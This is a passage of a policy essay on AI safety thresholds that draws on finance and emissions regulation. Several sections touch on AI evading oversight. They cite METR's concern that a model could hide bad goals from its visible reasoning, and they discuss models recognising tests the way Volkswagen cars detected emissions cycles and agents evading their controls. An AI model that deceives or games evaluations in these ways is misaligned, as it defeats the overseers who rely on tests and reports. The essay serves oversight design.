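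An earlier review shows that less redaction is possible. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the complete report, an internal critique of it, and written and spoken answers to questions. The report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to sabotage work in ways that would lead to catastrophe. Anthropic made relatively small redactions and marked each one, and METR judged them reasonable. When METR said readers needed to know how the company had ruled out a large jump in ability between models, Anthropic added a summary.

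METR agreed that the risk was low but disputed parts of Anthropic's argument. For example, it thought the model might pursue bad goals without revealing them in the written reasoning that testers could see. A draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had responded to the criticism. An outside reviewer can therefore improve a company's assessment even without the power to overrule it. But Anthropic invited METR to do the review, decided what METR could see, and could remove non-public material from the published version.

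Anthropic's policy requires outside review only at a very high capability level, although the company says it is trying to arrange regular reviews sooner. Karnofsky gives two reasons for not requiring it earlier. Anthropic would find it hard to answer an unfair conclusion in public without revealing secrets, and few organisations are both expert and independent. Many Anthropic employees know people at AI safety nonprofits and could become major donors to them, while government agencies may not want to comment publicly on one company's practices.

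### A contract that let one side declare AGI

A developer subject to a safety threshold has an incentive to declare it crossed too late. Under its contract with Microsoft, OpenAI had an incentive to declare too early. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, the companies agreed that Microsoft's licence would cover only technology that came before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had built AGI. That declaration could have cut Microsoft off from the most valuable technology it had paid to develop.

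The definition gave the board wide discretion, since nobody had specified which work counted or how to test for it. *The Information* reported in December 2024 that the companies had also agreed on a financial test, under which OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Profits are easier to measure than general intelligence, but a company could earn that much from a popular product that falls well short of AGI, or build AGI and earn nothing from it for years.

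In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. They also limited the effect of the panel's finding. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 even if the panel confirmed AGI, while its rights to the underlying research would end in 2030, or earlier if the panel confirmed AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. In April 2026 the companies agreed that these payments would instead continue until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, up to a total cap.

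The companies first let one party declare the threshold crossed, then gave the decision to outsiders, and then replaced it with a date. A date worked for them because the contract only had to divide money, and both sides could estimate what several more years of payments were worth. A safety rule that replaced its trigger with a date would take effect regardless of how dangerous the technology was by then.

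### Evaluators whom the company does not choose

Several bills would take some of the measuring away from developers. According to *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026), California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. Auditors ordinarily arrive after the work is done and see what the company prepares. Two California bills, both introduced on 7 December 2026, would give outsiders more regular access.

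Under AB 1, the state would assign evaluators to work inside developers above the bill's research-spending threshold, so a company couldn't pick the most lenient evaluator. Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use and before release. The assessment before internal use matters for a threshold on AI-accelerated research, because a model can speed up research for months before any customer sees it.

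AB 1 would also give companies less discretion over which incidents to report. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote the bill, says it is unclear whether any of the past year's incidents, even the attack on Hugging Face, met the reporting threshold in current law. Much of what the public knows about them comes from voluntary disclosure. The bill would expand the definition of a reportable incident to include such losses of control and require a report within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives are in imminent danger. The state's emergency office could then issue orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it.

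Embedded evaluators would still work beside the company's staff every day and rely on them to explain unfamiliar systems, which could make the evaluators reluctant to report unwelcome findings. The state would also have to find enough qualified people without close ties to the industry, and Karnofsky describes a shortage of them. Rotating evaluators between companies would reduce their reluctance but worsen the shortage, since each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems.

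SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would require leading developers to publish monthly figures on the computing power they use for safety work and for advancing capabilities, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). Independent evaluators would verify the figures. The bill would cap the share of computing power that a company could devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Companies would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The emergency office would review and adjust the cap and the waiting period every quarter. Senator Josh Becker, who introduced the bill, said it would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories and that the cost of the evaluation was still being worked out.

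A quarterly adjustment is far quicker than the legislative updates in the previous section, but it gives one agency a lot of power. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* reports that the office would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options before imposing a limit. The office could also require that a minimum share of computing power go toward reducing risk.

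An evaluator can more easily verify how much computing power a project used than what the project was for. An experiment that makes a model follow instructions more reliably might count as safety work, capability work or both, and the company would have an incentive to choose the most favourable label. A cap on a share also lets the amount grow with the total, so if the limit were 20% and a company tripled its computing power, it could triple the amount it used for self-improvement. Mowshowitz, who endorses both bills, reports that Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, thinks AB 1 seems good but worries about using fractional compute caps in SB 27. Mowshowitz says he would not have supported a bill like SB 27 a year earlier, for fear that officials would implement it badly or too aggressively, but now thinks the danger is urgent enough to accept that risk.

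Congress is considering similar arrangements. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

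The difference between approving and blocking matters when the evidence is unclear and the regulator can't decide. A model that needs approval then stays off the market, whereas one that the regulator would have to act to block can be released.

### Who bears the burden when no test gives an answer

Even with better access, evaluators can still be unable to tell whether a threshold has been crossed. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and could not say whether progress was 1.3 or 3 times as fast as before. A law therefore has to state what happens when competent, independent evaluators cannot reach a conclusion.

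Whether a law should impose a safeguard can depend on what the safeguard costs. In the earlier example, a model still has a 19% chance of being dangerous after testing. If a safeguard would prevent $100 million in damage on average when the model is dangerous, it is worth $19 million. A law should therefore impose it if it costs $2 million but not if it costs $50 million, even though the evidence is the same. If the safeguard would prevent ten times as much damage, it would be worth $190 million, and imposing it would be justified even at $50 million.

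When safeguards are cheap and the possible harm is very large, the developer should have to show that the risk is low. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard worked roughly this way, and the company kept selling the model with the protections in place. The developer also holds most of the evidence, so if the public had to prove that a model was dangerous, a company could win by redacting what it knew.

A pause is harder to justify on this basis, because the evidence can stay unclear for a long time. Anthropic could not resolve its uncertainty about biological weapons in nine months, and a rule that stopped development until the uncertainty was resolved might have stopped it for longer than anyone intended. A legislature could instead let a regulator order a short pause when the evidence is unclear, and require a new finding for each extension. The developer would have to hand over its evidence at the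 start, so that it could not gain by delaying until the pause expired.

Karnofsky objects to one company carrying the burden while its competitors do not, but he does not object to putting it on developers in general. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry would, like drug regulation, require every developer to argue that its models' risks are low. A law that covers all the leading developers in a country addresses much of his objection, but competitors abroad would still not carry the burden.

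## Deciding what happens at the threshold: the record in finance

Once a regulator has declared a threshold crossed, the law can make the consequence automatic or let officials choose what to do. An automatic consequence makes it harder for officials to put off an unpopular step, but it can also force the wrong step if the threshold relies on a bad measure. For this reason, the Bank of England refused to tie its interest rate mechanically to unemployment. Financial regulators have tried both approaches with weak banks, bonds that absorb a bank's losses, investment funds and stock markets.

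### Prompt corrective action: automatic steps, late measure

Hundreds of American banks and savings institutions failed in the 1980s, and critics blamed regulators for reacting too slowly. GAO's 1991 report *Bank Supervision* found that regulators could and should have acted more strongly in 37 of the 72 cases it examined. Banks short of capital were more likely to improve when regulators used their strongest powers. GAO proposed "tripwires", specific unsafe practices that would oblige regulators to act.

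Congress passed a law that year creating a system called prompt corrective action. The system is based on a bank's capital, the part of its funding that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank that has $100 million in assets and owes $92 million has $8 million of capital. Regulators compare capital with the bank's total assets and with its risk-weighted assets, a total in which safer assets count for less. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) lists the thresholds of the time. Tier 1 capital is the most reliable kind, mostly shareholders' equity.

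| Category | Total capital, share of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital, share of risk-weighted assets | Tier 1 capital, share of total assets | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | 6% or more | 5% or more | Nothing |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% or more | 4% or more | 4% or more | Limits on deposits bought through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Under 8% | Under 4% | Under 4% | The bank must produce a plan to restore its capital |
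| Significantly undercapitalised | Under 6% | Under 3% | Under 3% | Stricter measures, such as dismissing managers |
| Critically undercapitalised | – | – | Tangible equity of 2% or less | Regulators must generally close the bank within 90 days |

A bank has to meet all three ratios to stay in the top two categories. A bank with ratios of 9%, 6% and 3.5%, for example, is undercapitalised because the third is too low.

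The financial crisis that began in 2007 was the system's first serious test. Between January 2006 and September 2010, 569 banks fell into one of the three lowest categories. By the end of that period, 270 had failed, 46 had dissolved at little or no cost to the deposit insurance fund, 223 were still in trouble, and only 30 had recovered.

Congress had wanted early action to keep bank failures from costing the insurance fund money, but all 270 banks that failed after dropping below the top two capital categories caused losses to the fund. The median loss was 27.7% of a bank's assets, compared with 29.1% for the 25 banks that failed without dropping below those categories. After allowing for differences in the banks' condition, GAO estimated that prompt corrective action had reduced losses by one to three percentage points, a difference that chance could explain.

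The main reason is that a bank's capital falls when the bank records a loss, which may be long after borrowers stop paying. At the end of 2007, loans in serious arrears and repossessed property made up 3.2% of assets at the banks that would later fail, compared with 1.0% at healthy ones. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010. Nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for two quarters or less, which left little time for a recovery plan to work.

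Regulators often knew a bank was in trouble long before it failed. Of 252 failed banks that GAO reviewed, 82.5% had been on a watch list in the two years before they failed, and the median time between listing and failure was 631 days. The 1991 law gave regulators powers they could have used in that time, including standards for management, earnings and loan quality, but it let them decide whether to use those powers. In many cases they took no enforcement action or waited until the final days before failure. The law required action only on low capital, which appeared later than problems in those other areas.

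The automatic steps still had some value. State officials told to keep a hopeless bank open could point to a federal law that required its closure. The 90-day deadline gave buyers time to examine a failing bank's assets, which led to higher bids. Banks also held more capital than they needed, to stay well away from the thresholds.

GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers based on other measures, and the regulators generally agreed. Higher capital thresholds and a new ratio for common equity took effect in 2015. These changed the numbers and the definition of capital but did not add an early-warning measure.

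### Silicon Valley Bank: 31 warnings

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian bank used by technology companies, was in the top capital category when it failed in March 2023. It had bought long-term bonds while interest rates were low, and they lost value when rates rose. By the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity were worth about $15 billion less than their value in its accounts, a gap almost as large as its equity of about $16 billion. Its capital ratios still looked healthy because accounting rules did not require it to deduct such losses unless it sold the bonds.

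On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed it on the morning of 10 March. Prompt corrective action never required them to do anything, because the bank went from the top capital category to failure without passing through the lower ones.

Supervisors had seen many of the bank's problems. According to Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, three times the average for similar banks. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors had not fully understood the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not done enough to fix the ones they found. PBS's *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank executives, itself in bank failure* reports that these misjudgements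 also kept the bank's supervisory ratings high.

A trigger based on unresolved warnings might have forced earlier action, for instance by requiring regulators to stop a bank from growing once it had twice as many warnings as its peers. But supervisors write the warnings, and one who thought the restriction too harsh could leave out the warning that would trigger it, much as a company might hide a fifth AI incident. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) instead recommends more guidance for supervisors and a focus on forward-looking risks as well as financial indicators. That could help supervisors notice trouble, but it doesn't oblige them to act.

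### Bonds that turn into capital

When a bank is in trouble, private investors are usually reluctant to give it more capital, and the government may have to. Contingent convertible bonds, known as CoCos, raise the money in advance. Investors receive interest in good times, but if a trigger fires, the bank cancels the bond or turns it into shares.

Suppose a bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, $8 billion of common equity and $2 billion of contingent convertible bonds (CoCos) that it will cancel if equity falls below 5.125% of those assets. That is the lowest trigger that international rules allow for a bond to count as "additional Tier 1" (AT1) capital. A loss of $3 billion cuts equity to $5 billion, or 5%. The bank cancels the bonds, so it owes $2 billion less, and its equity rises to $7 billion, or 7%.

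Avdjiev, Kartasheva and Bogdanova (2013) describe the drawbacks of each kind of trigger in *CoCos*. A trigger based on a bank's accounts, for example, can fire too late. In 2008, Citibank's official capital ratios were comfortably above the minimum even when the stock market valued the whole bank at 1% of its risk-weighted assets. Had Citibank issued contingent convertible bonds (CoCos) with this kind of trigger, it would have needed a government rescue before the trigger fired.

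A trigger based on the share price would react faster, but it could bring on the crisis. Bondholders who would receive many new shares on conversion could bet against the existing shares and push the price down until the trigger fired. Avdjiev and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling "death spiral".

The remaining option is to let a supervisor decide when the bank can no longer survive without help. This avoids waiting for slow accounts, but investors can't easily predict when the supervisor will act. Banks issued $521 billion of CoCos between 2009 and 2015. According to VoxEU's *The real consequences of CoCo issuance*, bonds with only a discretionary trigger made up 44% of that total, and the rest also had a numerical trigger.

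### Credit Suisse: a write-down at twice the threshold

Credit Suisse had issued bonds with both kinds of trigger. After years of scandals and losses, the bank lost large amounts of deposits in October 2022 and again in March 2023, when the failure of Silicon Valley Bank alarmed investors. finews.asia's *AT1 Drama* puts its capital ratio at 14% in mid-March. The regulatory minimum was 10%, and the bonds' numerical trigger was 7%. If its risk-weighted assets had stayed the same, the bank would have had to lose half its capital to reach that trigger.

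On 19 March the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take over Credit Suisse, and the financial regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to cancel all its AT1 bonds, which had a face value of about 16.5 billion Swiss francs. Shareholders normally lose everything before bondholders lose anything, but Credit Suisse's shareholders received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs.

FINMA (2023) gave two grounds for the write-down. First, the bonds' terms provided for cancellation in a "viability event", in particular if the bank received extraordinary government support, and the government had just guaranteed emergency loans to the bank. Second, the government had issued an emergency ordinance that day authorising FINMA to order it.

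About 3,000 investors appealed, and in October 2025 the Federal Administrative Court sided with them on both points (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). Credit Suisse had met its capital requirements, and the state's help had supplied liquidity, the cash a bank needs to pay depositors. The court held that the bonds existed to replenish capital, so help with liquidity did not count as a viability event. It also found the ordinance unconstitutional. It revoked FINMA's order but did not decide whether investors would get their bonds back.

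Bahar (2025), in *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law*, considers this reasoning too formal. Depositors were leaving because they expected further losses, which would eventually have reduced the bank's capital too. The authorities judged that Credit Suisse could not have survived the weekend without a large injection of capital. The cancelled bonds and a state guarantee of 9 billion francs together gave UBS a cushion of about 25 billion, and UBS might have refused the deal without it. Investors had also seen the danger, since the bonds were trading at about 30% of face value.

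Bahar has the better account of the bank's condition, but that does not settle what the contract allowed. Credit Suisse itself had told the authorities by email that afternoon that the terms did not permit a write-down. Much of the dispute would have been avoided if the contract had specified whether guaranteed loans counted as government support. An AI law that lets a regulator act when a model poses an "unreasonable danger" invites the same kind of dispute, which courts may take years to settle. Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) reports that the AT1 case was still before Switzerland's highest court in October 2026. That court had just upheld the government's cancellation of Credit Suisse bonuses, finding that the lower court had read the law too narrowly. The ruling may encourage FINMA, although the two cases concern different powers.

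British and European officials would have had a stronger legal basis for a write-down. Slaughter and May's *AT1 Write-down and conversion triggers* explains that UK and EU legislation already gives the authorities power to write down such bonds, so they need not rely on contracts like Credit Suisse's.

The bonds could also have helped earlier. Credit Suisse was free to stop paying interest on them, which would have saved money immediately, but it kept paying despite several quarters of losses. The Swiss National Bank notes in its *Financial Stability Report 2023* (2023) that cancelling the payments might have alarmed investors and made borrowing even harder. It also concludes more generally that official ratios are narrow measures and can delay corrective action when a bank is under stress.

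According to Business Recorder, the central bank now wants banks in difficulty to suspend interest and buybacks sooner, and wants the bonds to convert into equity earlier. Making the suspension automatic would reduce the alarm it causes. When a bank chooses to stop paying, investors may suspect that its managers know of worse problems than it has disclosed. They would learn nothing new from a suspension required of every bank after, say, four quarters of losses, because the bank would already have published those losses.

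### Money market funds: a line that investors could see

Companies and households keep cash they may need soon in money market funds. "Prime" funds lend it for short periods to banks and other companies. Investors expect to be able to withdraw at any time, but a fund can't sell all its loans quickly without taking a loss, and those who leave last bear most of that loss. After a run on prime funds in 2008, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried to give funds a way to slow withdrawals.

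The SEC's 2014 rule for money market funds, which took full effect in 2016, based its threshold on weekly liquid assets, which are holdings that a fund can turn into cash within about a week. If these fell below 30% of a prime fund's assets, its board could choose to charge departing investors up to 2% or stop withdrawals for up to ten business days. Each fund had to publish its percentage of weekly liquid assets daily.

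An investor could therefore work out how close a fund was to the line. If it starts with a share w of its assets in liquid form and pays withdrawals entirely from them, the share of the fund that must leave before it reaches 30% is:

x = (w − 0.30) / 0.70

Under the SEC's 2014 rules, a money market fund could charge a fee on withdrawals or suspend them once its weekly liquid assets fell below 30% of its total assets. If a fund starts at 45% and meets withdrawals from those liquid assets, investors have to withdraw more than a fifth of its money to bring it down to the threshold, compared with only 4.3% for a fund that starts at 33%. Anyone in the second fund who expects a few others to leave has reason to leave before them.

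Investors also earned little by waiting. Suppose a prime fund pays 0.3 percentage points a year more than a fund that holds only government debt. Staying another month earns an extra 0.025%, while a 2% charge costs 80 times as much, so it pays to leave if the chance of the charge that month is more than 1.25%. A company that needs the money for wages may leave at an even lower probability, since a ten-day suspension could be worse than a charge.

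In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors withdrew about $100 billion, or 30% of assets, from publicly offered prime funds for institutions in two weeks. The economists Lei Li, Yi Li, Marco Macchiavelli and Xing Zhou found that money left faster from funds whose liquid assets were closer to the 30% threshold, and concluded that the possibility of restrictions might have made the run worse. Investors may also have left those funds because a fund with little cash is riskier under any rule. Fund managers' behaviour is further evidence that the threshold itself mattered. To avoid dropping below it, some sold longer-term holdings into a falling market instead of using the liquid assets they held for emergencies.

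No fund imposed a charge or stopped withdrawals, not even the one that fell below the threshold. The run eased after the Federal Reserve offered to lend against the funds' assets. The threat of restrictions therefore did harm, and the restrictions never served the purpose for which the SEC had designed them.

In 2023 the SEC removed funds' power under this rule to stop withdrawals and no longer tied withdrawal charges to the 30% threshold. It raised the minimum for weekly liquid assets from 30% to 50%, but a fund may fall below that in a crisis if it then rebuilds its liquidity. Institutional prime funds must now charge departing investors when net withdrawals exceed 5% of assets in a day, unless the cost of meeting those withdrawals is negligible. The charge reflects the fund's estimated cost of selling assets to pay them.

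The new charge also starts at a threshold, but it gives investors less reason to run. If selling assets costs the fund 0.5% of each withdrawal, the investors who leave pay that 0.5%, so leaving early no longer shifts the cost onto those who stay. Investors also can't see how close the fund is to the 5% threshold until the day's orders are in, though some may still leave a day early if they expect heavy withdrawals.

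### Circuit breakers: how far apart to set the steps

A stock market circuit breaker stops trading after prices fall by a set percentage, to give traders time to think and find buyers. The trigger is automatic because a committee could not meet fast enough. Prices react immediately, unlike bank capital, but they are a flawed trigger because traders who watch the limit help determine when the market reaches it.

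China introduced a circuit breaker on 1 January 2016. A move of 5% in its main index of large companies, up or down, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% ended it for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the market fell 5%, then reached the 7% limit within about six minutes of reopening. On 7 January it reached that limit about two minutes after reopening, and trading lasted less than 15 minutes in total. The regulator suspended the system that evening and acknowledged a "magnet effect", in which traders sell as a limit approaches for fear of being unable to sell later.

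American exchanges had made a similar mistake. In 1988 they set their first limits in points of the Dow Jones index rather than percentages. The lower limit, 250 points, was then a fall of about 12%. They raised it to 350 points in 1997, but the index had risen much further, and on 27 October a 350-point fall was only 4.5%. Trading stopped for half an hour, and the index reached the next limit about 25 minutes after trading resumed. The following year the exchanges switched to percentages and set the limits much further apart.

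| System | First halt | Next limit | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, October 1997 | 4.5% | 7.1% (closed for the day) | 2.6 points |
| China, January 2016 | 5% | 7% (closed for the day) | 2 points |
| United States since 2013 | 7% | 13% (another pause); 20% closes the market | 6 points |

The gap to the next limit matters even if nobody panics. Suppose that in the hour after trading resumes, prices drift at random with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The chance of touching a limit 2 points lower during that hour is about 32%, compared with about 0.3% for a limit 6 points lower. Fear of reaching the limit raises these probabilities, and it should raise them more when the limit is close.

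The current American system stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020. Each time, trading resumed after 15 minutes and the market did not fall to the second limit of 13%, though it closed 12% down on 16 March. These cases show that a market can fall past the first limit without quickly falling to the next. A working group formed by the exchanges concluded that the pauses had helped calm the market without causing harm. But the exchanges were judging their own rule, and the Federal Reserve was taking emergency measures in the same weeks, so four halts can't show how much of the calm came from the pauses.

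### Matching the step to the evidence

The usual remedy for a harsh threshold is to replace one large consequence with several smaller ones. Prompt corrective action had graduated steps, but all of them depended on capital, so the mild ones came almost as late as the severe ones. China's two steps were so close together that the first gave no protection from the second. An AI law could begin with an outside evaluation, then restrict a model's release, and halt training only at the last step. If an evaluation takes eight weeks and the most advanced models usually go from the first threshold to the last in four weeks, the steps must be further apart or the evaluation must start sooner.

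The early steps can use measures that are too unreliable to justify the later ones. GAO built a model from banks' loan quality, earnings, cash and sources of funding as well as their capital. In early 2008, the model's estimated chance of failure within a year averaged 20% for banks that later failed without triggering prompt corrective action, and 3% for healthy banks. If regulators had acted on every bank with a 20% chance, and the estimates were accurate, about four out of five actions would have been false alarms. That error rate is acceptable for an extra inspection but not for closing a bank.

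Early measures help only if someone acts on them, and bank supervisors often did not. A law can reduce delay and still leave room for judgement by making a step take effect unless an official stops it and explains why in writing. Prompt corrective action works this way at its last stage, where regulators can keep a critically undercapitalised bank open past 90 days if they document why another course would be better.

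A rush to beat the threshold needs a different remedy. Suppose the first AI model to cross a threshold started a six-month pause on new releases by every developer. A company with an almost finished model would have reason to test it less and release it before a rival crossed the threshold. Lawmakers could weaken that incentive as the SEC did, by removing the gain from going first. They could apply the same conditions to models released in the months before the pause. Keeping the threshold secret would be a worse solution, because developers could not prepare safeguards for it.

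A rule also needs a way to switch off. If it switches on and off at the same value, small fluctuations around that value can make it start and stop repeatedly. Engineers avoid this with a gap between the two values, called hysteresis. For example, a thermostat may turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21.

Suppose a law requires extra monitoring when an AI developer has more than three incidents per billion tasks in a quarter. One developer's true rate is exactly three, but chance makes the quarterly figures vary around it independently, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

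| Monitoring ends when the figure falls below | Chance of ending in any quarter | Average length of monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 50% | 6 months |
| 2.5 | 16% | 19 months |
| 2.0 | 2.3% | 11 years |

With no gap, the duty starts or stops every six months on average, even though the developer's safety has not changed. With a gap of 0.5, it starts or stops about once a year. A gap of 1.0 makes the duty almost permanent, so the developer has a strong reason to keep its figure from ever rising above three, by running safer systems or by reporting fewer incidents.

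Instead of setting a lower threshold for leaving a rule than for entering it, a law can require a firm to stay past the threshold for a set time. When an American bank has to restore its capital, its parent company must guarantee that the bank will follow its restoration plan. The guarantee lasts until the bank has been adequately capitalised, on average, in each of four consecutive quarters. The same method would suit the $500 million revenue threshold in the state AI laws. If the extra duties lapsed only after two consecutive years below that threshold, a developer would not dismantle its audit arrangements after one low year and then have to rebuild them.

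## Protecting the measurement from cheating: the record in emissions rules

Graded consequences don't work if a company can falsify the figure that triggers them. Regulators of air pollution have dealt with this problem for decades. Volkswagen's cars were programmed to detect the official test, the air over American cities was cleaner on days when monitors were running, and Chinese cities reported less pollution than they had. American power plants, by contrast, have a good record of reporting their sulphur emissions. The European carbon market's figures are accurate, but the rule that uses them can push the market in the wrong direction.

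### Cars that recognised the test

Before selling a car, a manufacturer has to show that the car meets limits on pollutants such as nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs. Regulators used to rely almost entirely on a laboratory test, in which a driver runs the car on rollers, following a published timetable of speeds. The European timetable lasted just under 20 minutes. Using the same timetable for every car made the results comparable, but it also meant that engineers could program a car to recognise the timetable.

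Volkswagen used software to cheat on emissions tests in about 11 million diesel cars. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned full emissions controls on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Contag, Li and colleagues reconstructed the method from the engine software in *How They Did It* (2017). The software tracked how far the car had travelled since the engine started, and kept the emissions controls on as long as the distance over time stayed close to that of the European test. A car covers about 4 km in the first 13 minutes of that test, while a commuter who has reached a motorway by then will have gone much further. In a talk transcribed on Amara, one of the researchers says he found this check under the name "acoustic function". He confirmed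 it by driving his own Volkswagen through the test cycle and recording the data.

Road tests exposed the cars in 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), put portable analysers in three diesel cars. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the NOx limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so diesel technology alone could not explain the gap.

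Volkswagen blamed technical faults and began a recall in December 2014. According to jmason.ie's *How they did it* (2017), a summary of the Contag paper, Passat software dated 3 December 2014 also checked the angle of the steering wheel, which barely moves when a car is on rollers. Volkswagen was making its test detection more precise while regulators were asking about the cars. California's regulator retested the cars after the recall and found that they still polluted too much. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that they had a second calibration meant only for certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*.

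That month EPA told all carmakers that it was adding tests designed to find such software, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*. It declined to describe the tests. Since September 2017, the EU has required new models to pass a road test of 90 to 120 minutes in towns, on country roads and on motorways. A road test is harder to cheat than a laboratory test, but its results vary more, so the threshold has to allow for a larger error. The EU at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx on the road, and from 2020 1.43 times.

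Engineers can also learn the limits of a road test, such as its temperature range. Testers can respond by changing one condition at a time and looking for a sudden change in emissions. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* describes a seven-step method of this kind, tried on two Mercedes cars. Running a longer test can also be enough. Contag and colleagues found that the Fiat 500X restricted its emissions controls to the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, so a 40-minute test would have caught it.

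AI models can also recognise tests. Field measurement would work best for checking how a model behaves. A regulator could compare how often an agent evades its controls in tests and in real work. A large gap would be a warning sign, as it was for the two Volkswagens.

Field measurement would reveal much less about a model's dangerous abilities than about a car's emissions. A diesel car emits NOx on every trip, but very few users ask a model to help make a virus, and filters block many of those requests. Testers also can't find out whether a model detects tests by reading the software. Contag and colleagues analysed code that engineers had written, but a model's weights contain no labelled function for detecting tests, and a model can learn to detect them without anyone intending it. For these abilities, evaluators have to rely on varied tests that the developer has never seen.

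### Clean air one day in six

A polluter that knows the date of a test can reduce its emissions for that day without having to detect the test itself. Many American monitoring stations measure particles in the air only one day in six, on dates that EPA publishes in advance. Using satellite images of the monitored areas, Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found that air quality was significantly worse on the days when the monitors were off.

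Weekly routines and weather can't easily explain this result. A six-day cycle moves through the week, so each weekday is monitored equally often, and weather doesn't follow a six-day cycle. Satellites measure haze through the whole depth of the atmosphere, so they are an imperfect guide to the air people breathe, but that error should be about the same on monitored and unmonitored days.

Zou found that the gap came from short-term cuts in pollution on monitored days, especially when a city was at risk of breaking the limit. Cities also issued more air quality warnings on those days, which suggests local governments helped coordinate the cuts. According to the American Economic Association, the counties with the largest gaps tended to have more wood product manufacturing and mining.

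Even a small difference in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days can change whether an area complies with the law. Suppose the yearly limit is 12 units and monitors run one day in six. If pollution averages 11.7 on monitored days and 12.3 on the others, the area complies with an official average of 11.7, although the true average is 12.2.

Measuring every day would solve the problem, and random dates would reduce it if the polluters and the people running the monitors could not learn them in advance. But local agencies run many of the monitors and can switch them off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) tested more than 1,300 monitors across the United States for suspicious shutdowns at times when pollution was likely to be high. They found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that fitted this pattern. That is a small minority,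 though a statistical test can miss an agency that cheats only occasionally. They consider filling gaps in the data with estimates from nearby monitors or satellites.

An AI developer can tell when outsiders are watching even more easily than a factory can, because evaluators need accounts and appointments. A regulator could instead wait until the end of each quarter, pick 50 hours from that quarter at random, and demand complete records of what the company's agents did in those hours. To stop the company from editing the records first, the law could require it to deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the log. The regulator would still need rules to protect customers' private data, which air samples don't contain.

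### Cities that kept their own meters

Chinese cities used to measure their own air pollution, and the central government judged city leaders by the results. A day counted as a "blue sky day" if the city's air pollution index was 100 or lower, and officials had targets for the number of such days. The economists Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang examined cities' reports from 2001 to 2010. In about half the cities, they found a suspicious break at the cutoff, with too many days just below it and too few just above.

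Checking for this kind of manipulation doesn't require a second instrument. Suppose a city reports 60 days with an index from 96 to 100 and 20 days from 101 to 105. Without manipulation, the two counts should be close. If each of the 80 days were equally likely to fall in either range, the chance of 60 or more falling in the lower one would be less than one in 100,000.

The check fails if officials reduce every figure by the same percentage, because the reports then show no break at the cutoff. Another comparison could detect this. In the early 2010s the central government automated the monitoring stations, so that readings went straight to Beijing. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) made 654 comparisons of reported pollution just before and just after automation. The reported amount of coarse particles rose immediately by 35% and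 stayed higher, although automating a station would not change the amount in the air.

If the new readings were right, the old ones were about 74% of the true level, so a day recorded at the legal limit would have been about 35% above it. Greenstone and colleagues found more under-reporting in poorer cities. New instruments might read higher than old ones even without fraud, but that would not easily explain this pattern. Internet searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation, which suggests that the false figures had led people to protect themselves too little.

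Cheating continued after monitoring was automated. In 2016, officials in the city of Xi'an got into a monitoring station and stuffed cotton into the air inlet, so the equipment worked correctly but measured filtered air. A court sent seven people to prison the next year.

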